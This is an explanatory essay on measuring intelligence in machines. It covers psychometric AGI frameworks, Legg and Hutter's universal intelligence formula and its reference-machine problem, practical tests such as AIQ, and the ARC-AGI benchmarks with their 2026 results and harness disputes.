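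Gignac and Szodorai (2024) similarly judged in *Defining Intelligence* that the evidence so far supported "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence. In people, achievement is what someone has learned, such as French vocabulary, while intelligence is closer to the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Their conclusion predates the strongest current models. Better results on new problems could overturn it, but an IQ score from published questions could not, because it does not separate achievement from intelligence.

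Some evidence points to a general factor among machines. According to *A Definition of AGI*, Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that AI systems' varied capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. But this might just mean that models learn more of everything from larger training runs.

Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid ask whether researchers disagree about giving human tests to machines partly because they have different tests in mind, some much broader than others. Two recent proposals involve tests about as broad as any in psychology.

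### Ten abilities, ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* came out in October 2025. Its 33 authors included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the psychometrician Kevin McGrew, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI. They based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow to some degree. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory arranges mental abilities in levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as mentally rotating a shape at the bottom.

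Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of an "AGI score". A model that scores 100% meets their standard for AGI, the level of a well-educated adult. The table gives an example task for each ability and the points they awarded to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
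| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with several dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
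| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that will not fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 57% in total, 30 points more than GPT-4 about two years earlier. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Another seven came from reasoning, although GPT-5 still scored zero on the card-sorting task. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the 57% score reflects the state of the technology in 2025.

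Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. A language model's stored knowledge stays fixed after training unless its developers train it further, so it has to learn the context of a job again in every session. Developers get around this by including the relevant documents and past messages in the text the model processes with each request. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. They think it is costly and will not work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. They see letting a model search for facts as a similar workaround, because it compensates for the model's inability to reliably recall what it has learned.

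The ten abilities come with descriptions and example tasks, but no fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a model by hand, using the best materials available, and publish an estimate. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues also advise testers to reword questions or substitute similar ones. But it also makes scores somewhat less reliable, because two careful graders could score the same model differently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that readers will have to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

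They acknowledge several other limits. The examples are in English and reflect one culture. Weighting the abilities equally is only one reasonable choice, and a total can hide a severe weakness. A model that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage, for example, would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. The merits of the total are part of a wider dispute about combining abilities into one number.

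An AGI score of 100% means mastery of everything on the list, whereas an IQ of 100 is an actual average. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this mastery from merely having a college degree. Their sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many well-educated adults would miss one or both. So a score of 57% does not mean that GPT-5 did better than 57% of people, or that it has 57% of an ordinary graduate's abilities. Without scores from a sample of adults, nobody can say how far below 100% a typical adult would score.

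The theory behind the list also comes from correlations among people, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's warning applies to it. A machine's abilities may not group together in the same way. That would invalidate a score that relied on a few tests to predict the rest, as a short IQ test does. It matters less for a long checklist of things people can do, because the tester tries to examine each one directly. But the checklist can't be complete, and wherever a few questions stand for a whole field of knowledge, the tester again assumes that the machine's knowledge is distributed like a person's.

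### Google DeepMind's percentiles

Five months later, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind published a rival framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They criticised existing efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for leaving out parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their co-author Shane Legg had objected to psychometric tests for machines, with Hutter, nearly twenty years before.

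Their list has ten entries too. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer is a guess. Executive functions include planning and suppressing a tempting but wrong response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

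They propose giving each system many tasks for every faculty, in varied formats and with private questions to prevent contamination. An independent third party would audit the tasks and the results. The formats need to vary because private questions alone would not have stopped the Perl program, which passed tests whose questions it had never seen but would have failed if the formats had been unfamiliar.

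The framework calls for some tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. This could raise the problem Dowe and Hernández-Orallo saw with CAPTCHAs, but the risk is smaller here because the framework also calls for tasks that test the limits of human ability, and each task has to belong to a faculty that psychologists have identified in people.

To set the human baseline, a large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. They chose adults because many real-world tasks need knowledge that people gain by growing up and going to school. Whom to count as the human standard is a larger question, but testers could recruit the group proposed here.

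The resulting profile shows what percentage of the sample the system outperformed in each faculty. If a system does better than 80% of the sample at reasoning but only 20% at learning, the profile shows this serious weakness, which a total score could hide. Burnell and colleagues would expect a system below the human median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want to examine it further.

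Being above the median in every faculty is a much higher standard than being an average person. Half of the sample is above the median in any one faculty, but far fewer people are above it in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be. But people who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the share is higher. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, it would be one in eleven. A machine could therefore miss this standard and still have a better profile than most of the people in the sample.

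The two frameworks also disagree about how a machine may reach its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long inputs and searches as workarounds that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes and take no position on how it does so. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model on its own. Under their approach, a system that keeps good notes between conversations might get credit for memory.

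They admit that this has awkward consequences. A model's intelligence would depend on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A history quiz would no longer test memory if the system could look up the answers online. They leave such cases to be decided test by test, with the human participants getting the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz would still not test memory.

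Burnell and colleagues illustrated the profiles with hypothetical systems and did not score any real ones. In March 2026 they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties were public, so their questions could end up in models' training data. They were working with academic researchers on private replacements. They also said researchers still had to show how strongly each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks. Psychologists have that evidence for IQ in people, and it was one of the main reasons for giving machines human tests.

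## A mathematical measure for any agent

In 2012, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo called for a test that calculates difficulty mathematically, which they and a few others had been trying to build since the late 1990s. Its unit of measurement would come from the problems themselves, for example from the length of the computer program that generates them, rather than from how well people do.

### The case for a non-human unit

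A scale based on human scores can't rank a fly against a frog, because both would come last, or compare two machines that beat everyone in the norm sample. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test that could score any system, living or artificial, at any level of ability and any speed, including systems that nobody has built yet.

In one example, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and has three buttons. It gets a banana whenever it presses the button that matches the ball's cell. Nobody has to explain the task, and a robot can do a version of it with numbers in place of bananas. If the score depends only on the problem and the rewards, people can take the test too, but other test takers don't have to resemble them to score well.

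### Grading puzzles by the length of a program

The usual way to measure a problem without asking how many people fail it is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, because no program much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. (François Chollet later used the same mathematics in his own definition of intelligence.)

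The length of the program depends on the language. Theorists call the language, or the idealised computer that runs it, the *reference machine*. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so a string's complexities on two machines differ by at most the length of the translator.

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program prints, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to prove it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a substitute called Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the total, so very slow programs can be ruled out and the search for the best one ends.

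José Hernández-Orallo, of the Technical University of Valencia, used Kt to build the C-test. It consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, but a computer generates them and grades them by complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves two patterns. One runs backwards through a, z, y and x, and the other skips forwards through a, c and e, so the next letter is g.

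Every sequence has more than one possible continuation. Legg and Hutter give the example of 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. The polynomial 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, and its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor. The C-test includes a sequence only if one explanation is much simpler than all the others. This makes the right answer less a matter of opinion and reduces the effect of the choice of reference machine.

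The C-test is the series-completion test on which the Perl program slightly outscored people. Its problems have an exact measure of difficulty, but a programmer can still write a program that specializes in letter sequences. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that the test might cover only part of intelligence.

### Compressing text

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed scoring programs by how small they can make a large body of text by compressing it. Compression works by giving short codes to likely characters and long codes to unlikely ones, so a program must predict text well to compress it well. Good prediction requires grammar, knowledge of the world and some grasp of the text's argument. A program that predicted dialogue perfectly could produce the replies a person was likely to give, and so could pass Turing's test.

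People can also be scored on compression. In 2007 Legg and Hutter put the best programs at about 1.5 bits per character of English and people at about 1 bit. This means the programs gave the correct next character a probability of roughly 35%, and people gave it roughly 50%. At the time, the Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter set up, used a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia.

Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general intelligence. They also pointed out that a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world, but this knowledge helps little in compressing an encyclopedia. Today the compression test has another weakness as a comparison with people, because developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, and a high score shows that a model is good at the task it was trained for.

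### Universal intelligence

Someone taking the C-test or a compression test predicts what comes next but can't influence it. Legg and Hutter thought success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator", so they built their measure from tasks in which the test taker acts.

Legg and Hutter call the test taker an *agent* and everything it deals with an *environment*. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one head wins only 18% of the time and guessing two wins 81%, so an intelligent agent would notice the bias and change its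 guess. They believe that seemingly any game, problem or test can take this form.

They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

and its symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. It can be anything that chooses actions in the light of what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.
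- μ is a single environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight in the total.
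- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added up over all the environments in E.
- Υ(π) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose weights that follow Occam's razor. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, because someone writing programs by tossing a coin would be half as likely to produce a particular program if it were one bit longer.

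The limit on total reward settles how much future rewards should count, because the environment itself determines when they come. A more common method shrinks rewards by a fixed percentage at each step. At 5% per step, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and any such horizon is too short for some task.

Legg and Hutter used the formula to rank some simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well at chess, but the rules of chess take a fairly long program to write down, so that environment has a small weight. Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, will earn some reward in a great many environments, so it ranks above Deep Blue. A learner that also remembers the previous step ranks higher still, because it can handle, for example, an environment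 that rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run, ranks highest. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward given everything it has seen. Between such extremes, it is usually difficult to prove that one complicated agent ranks above another.

The formula also ignores how much computing power an agent uses. Several other definitions count efficiency as part of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter argued that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

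### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A gets the full reward in the simplest and nothing in the other two, while agent B gets nothing in the simplest and the full reward in the other two. Now suppose a second reference machine reverses the complexities, so that the environment with the shortest program on the first machine has the longest on the second.

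| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| **A's universal intelligence** | | | **0.5** | **0.125** |
| **B's universal intelligence** | | | **0.375** | **0.75** |

A leads on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

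Even the result on the first machine is questionable, because A wins there by mastering a single very simple environment. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimated that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the total weight. All the others, including any interesting ones, would share the remaining 5%, so a genius who was bad at simple things would get a low score. Bill Hibbard suggested leaving out the simplest environments, but then the test could no longer measure agents of low ability.

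The disagreement between the two machines is the more serious problem. Complexities on two machines differ by at most the length of the translator, and a few hundred bits make little difference for long strings. But the measure uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of 2 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 4, which was enough to reverse the example, and a difference of 100 bits can change it by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

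Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing their measure's reference machine could change the ranking. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect could be. They proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, however stupid it looks, some reference machine gives it a score as close as one likes to the maximum. An AIXI built for one machine can likewise score close to the minimum on another. Their proof uses machines on which the shortest programs describe environments that permanently stop giving rewards as soon as the agent departs from a chosen behaviour. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

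The main reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter suggested using only simple ones, and expected that switching between them would matter little for highly intelligent agents. The choice also didn't much affect the rankings of their simple agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness added that very powerful agents should do well on any machine if they can first practise on sample environments to learn what to expect. These replies make the measure more usable but not absolute. The 2015 proof covers every mathematically allowed machine, so ruling out the perverse ones requires a further criterion. Legg and Hutter admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to identify the simplest machine.

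Giving every environment the same weight would not solve the problem of choosing a reference machine, because the "no free lunch" theorem implies that no method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. Some critics cite this theorem against the measure, and Legg and Hutter correctly answer that their weights are unequal. But one agent can then outrank another only because of those weights, which come from the reference machine.

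### Two ways to make the measure practical

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe listed what would have to change before anyone could use the measure as a test. It requires infinitely many environments and an infinite number of steps in each. Many of the environments would be useless. Some give the same reward whatever the agent does, and others have complex descriptions but seem simple to an agent interacting with them. For example, an agent might need to make one exact sequence of 20 choices between two doors to reach any of the interesting parts of an environment. An agent choosing at random would have less than one chance in a million of finding them.

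They therefore allowed only environments where the agent's actions can affect its rewards in every situation, and where an agent acting at random would average zero reward. They also replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a version of Kt that accounts for the environment's slowest response, since otherwise a test with only a few steps could take years.

Their *anytime test* also adapts to the agent, setting harder exercises when the agent does well and easier ones when it does badly. The tester can stop at any moment and get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), illustrates the advantage of adapting with donkeys and people in mazes. If every maze has just one more wall than the last, people will spend a long time on mazes suited to donkeys before they reach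 one that tests them. But an adaptive test's difficulty and estimate both swing widely at first, so an early estimate may be far off.

Legg and Veness kept closer to the original formula and estimated it by random sampling. They called their measure the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. A computer generates random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and each program serves as an environment. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over a large sample of these environments. The average needs no explicit weights because random sampling produces short programs more often, in the proportions the formula requires.

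Some random programs never finish, so Legg and Veness allowed each one 1,000 computing steps per turn and discarded those that needed more. About 90% stayed within the limit. They ran every program twice, the second time with all its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. When comparing two agents, they used the same programs for both, since otherwise one might get an easier sample.

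Legg and Veness acknowledged that much depended on their choice of BF, a very simple programming language. A language built around lists would favour agents good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour agents good at logic. BF favours small abstract problems, like the puzzles in some IQ tests. They thought the ideal might be a reference machine that resembled the real world, with three-dimensional space and basic physics, but this would be much harder to build. It would also make the measure less universal, because someone would have to decide which features of the world to include. They tested their prototype on several artificial agents but not on people.

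### People against Q-learning

Hernández-Orallo's group compared people and machines directly. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard learning program that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

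Each participant did seven exercises on a computer. An exercise showed between three and nine coloured squares, and the participant moved a symbol from square to square. Two other symbols, which the researchers called Good and Evil, each repeated a fixed sequence of moves. Landing on the same square as Good earned a positive reward, and landing on Evil's square earned a negative one. To do well, participants had to work out which symbol was which and predict where Good would go next. The instructions were to collect as much reward as possible, and did not mention Good or Evil. Each exercise lasted between 20 and 80 moves, and all seven together took 350 moves, or roughly 20 minutes.

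A perfect score would have been close to 1, and random moves would have averaged 0. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both did worse when the sequence of moves was more complex, although the effect was weaker in people.

With only 20 participants, the trial could not have detected a small difference. The published statistics are consistent with anything from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for the program. The comparison also favoured Q-learning in some ways. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for the program, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and kept the best. The people had no practice, and most of them told Insa Cabrera that they did not understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through. Many also found the colours distracting. But he expected university staff and doctoral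 students to be above average in ability, which should have helped the people's results.

Neither side did especially well. In a separate run of 10,000 moves on eight squares, Insa Cabrera tested a simple rule, which was to move onto Good's square whenever possible. With the advantage of having Good's symbol built in, the rule scored nearly 0.5, while Q-learning eventually reached about 0.625. The people in the trial had at most 80 moves per exercise, so their low scores may partly reflect how little time they had to learn.

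Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that one test could serve both people and machines without taking humans as its model, because only the display had to change. But they did not accept that people and Q-learning were equally intelligent. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought the test was probably not general enough. They had simplified it considerably, leaving out the adaptive part and making Good and Evil repeat their moves regardless of what the participant did. They saw a deeper problem in the weights, which favour simple patterns so strongly that environments rich enough to reward social skills or accumulated knowledge almost never appear. They warned that a test might work for people and for machines separately and still fail to measure both on the same scale.

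Legg and Hutter had allowed for a different explanation four years earlier. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, so they wondered whether people might have less universal intelligence than some learning programs. If so, the test may have scored Q-learning correctly. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected the equal scores based on what they already believed about people and Q-learning. Few people would disagree with them about such a simple program, but the same reasoning couldn't resolve a dispute about whether a machine was intelligent.

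The group next tried to make the environments richer. Random programs would almost never produce social behaviour, so Insa-Cabrera suggested filling the environments with other learning programs. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) studied several such programs as they cooperated and competed. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) wrote in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that some attempts to derive tests from formal definitions of intelligence had failed to produce one that could evaluate every kind of subject.

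## Learning unfamiliar tasks as quickly as people do

The researchers who found that Q-learning performed as well as 20 people had tuned the program beforehand but given the people no practice. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that such unequal preparation spoils most comparisons between machines and people, and that a test should measure how efficiently the test taker learns.

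### Why Chollet does not measure skill

Chollet points out that skill at a task depends on intelligence, on what the test taker knew at the outset, which he calls *priors*, and on how much it has practiced. A machine's makers control both its priors and its practice. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, they can make it as skilled at a given task as they like, so its score will not show how well it would handle other tasks.

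We can usually infer that skilled people are intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that are also useful for many other things. A chess program may instead owe its skill to its programmers' intelligence. Chollet concludes that a task can demonstrate a machine's intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. Sanghi and Dowe's IQ program illustrates his argument well, because its author supplied all its rules.

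Chollet accepts performance on a task as the right measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system. In that case, an employer might not care how the system acquired its skill, as long as it does the job. Chollet thinks the measure fails when people want a system to handle situations that its makers did not plan for.

He therefore defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, relative to three things:

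- *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts learning.
- *Experience* is the information it takes in while learning.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how far the situations in the test differ from those it has practised.

Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand. The first is more intelligent by this definition, unless she already knew a similar game. Roughly, Chollet's formula divides generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over the range of tasks. He defines all three using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate the result exactly, and he doesn't attempt to in his own test.

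*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. On that view, Chollet's test could measure an aspect of intelligence without capturing all of it.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet's test was a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. To keep priors equal, he used no words and relied only on knowledge close to what people are born with, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist and can move. The test is less universal than Legg and Hutter's, since a machine needs roughly human priors to do well, but Chollet was only trying to measure human-like intelligence.

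Each puzzle has a different rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and the test taker has to work it out from a few example pairs. One of the sample rules in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) is to remove everything except the largest structure. The first pair might show a large blue shape and two small red ones, then the blue shape alone. In the second pair the largest shape might be yellow, which shows that the rule isn't to keep blue shapes. The test taker then gets a new grid and has to produce the matching output.

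People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. The second version kept the grids but requires longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run competitions on the tests, tested the new puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable.

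In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The earlier puzzles supplied all the evidence at once, but in the games the player has to explore to find it, then work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Early levels are easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

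The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public ones should help less.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, to check that people could play them. Ten people attempted each game, without instructions and with about 20 minutes to finish. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It summarises the result as humans solving 100% of the games. This is easy to misread, because as many as eight people in ten may have failed a given game, and each person tried only about nine games.

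### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used. The baseline is the middle person's count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. If *h* is this baseline and *a* is the number of actions the system took, its score for the level is

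S = (h / a)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 115%

and a level that the system does not complete scores zero. (The equation in the foundation's paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try moves blindly until something works. Only moves in the game count, so thinking is free.

Later levels count for more of the score. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the fifth for 5/15.

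| Level | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 25 | 64% | 2/15 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 40 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 100 | 4% | 4/15 | 1.1% |
| 5 | Not completed | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |
| **Game score** | | | | **21.3%** |

A game's score also can't exceed the combined weight of the levels completed, which is 10/15 here, so a system can't make up for missing levels by being very efficient on others. The final score is the average over all the games.

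The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so a typical person would probably score well below 100%. At the March launch, the second-best of ten players set the baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. That standard was even stricter, and the foundation had relaxed it by April.

Systems that play quite differently can also get the same score. A system that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, and so does one that matches the baseline on levels worth a quarter of the total weight and fails the rest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the strongest models are closer to the second kind. Once they understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

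### Results to December 2026

The leading models scored around 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. The winning entry in that year's public competition reached 24%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's results table, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. The table gives the main scores on its private games for the two kinds of harness that ARC Prize now reports.

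| 2026 | System | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

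The last three standard-harness scores come from a news article, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and are less certain than the rest. ARC Prize's own table lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, with no harness given. Its scores for these models are close to 100% and presumably come from the adapter.

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competitions on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for a grand prize that had gone unclaimed since 2024. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the winning team, reports that the team scored 91.25% using open-source AI with no internet access. The best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, and the grand prize there remains unclaimed.

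### What the two harnesses do

In ARC-AGI-3, the harness is the software that sends the model each new grid, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. The foundation at first allowed only a minimal harness, because researchers who know the games can write in so much advice that the score reflects their intelligence and not the model's. It had asked researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation took this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. But it says the researchers worked on three other games, so the harness seems to have carried over to one new game but not the other.

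Scores on the public games reveal little, because the ARC Prize Foundation has shown that software that simply replays a person's moves scores 100% on them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues later reported a score of about 99% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. ARC Prize did not verify the score.

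OpenAI complained instead about the official harness discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, which meant the model had to work out the game again from whatever it had written in its replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of turning on two features of the company's ordinary service for developers. One kept the model's reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarised the older parts of a long session instead of cutting them off.

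The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3% and compares it with Sol's official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is doubtful because the 38.3% is probably a score on the easier public games. OpenAI's title claims a threefold increase, which fits Sol's earlier 13.3% on those games, while an increase from 7.8% would be almost fivefold.

Chollet accepted OpenAI's main point. He replied that the company could use general settings available to every customer, as long as it reported them and their cost, but still could not use a harness made for the benchmark.

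ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. Under the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the Standard harness to 99.9% in the adapter, and the better run cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. The information the model could keep between moves affected its score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness.

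ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the comparable one because every company's model gets the same interface, which is sensible for ranking models against each other. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since a person playing a game remembers her reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize itself used an adapter run to compare Astra with the median player, and found that Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

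### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that small games on a coloured grid are a narrow sample of what people can learn. The ARC Prize foundation replied in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games isolate novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. But these shared demands don't show that success at the games predicts success elsewhere. ARC Prize would need evidence like that linking IQ scores to school results. It acknowledged in its report on Astra that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

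The games may also measure perception rather than learning. A person sees a coloured picture, while a model may receive the same grid as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. The foundation had ruled this out in April because Opus 4.6 could solve a game in the same format with the Duke harness. That is weak evidence, since the harness let the model run its own code on the record of the game, and the code could have handled some of the perception.

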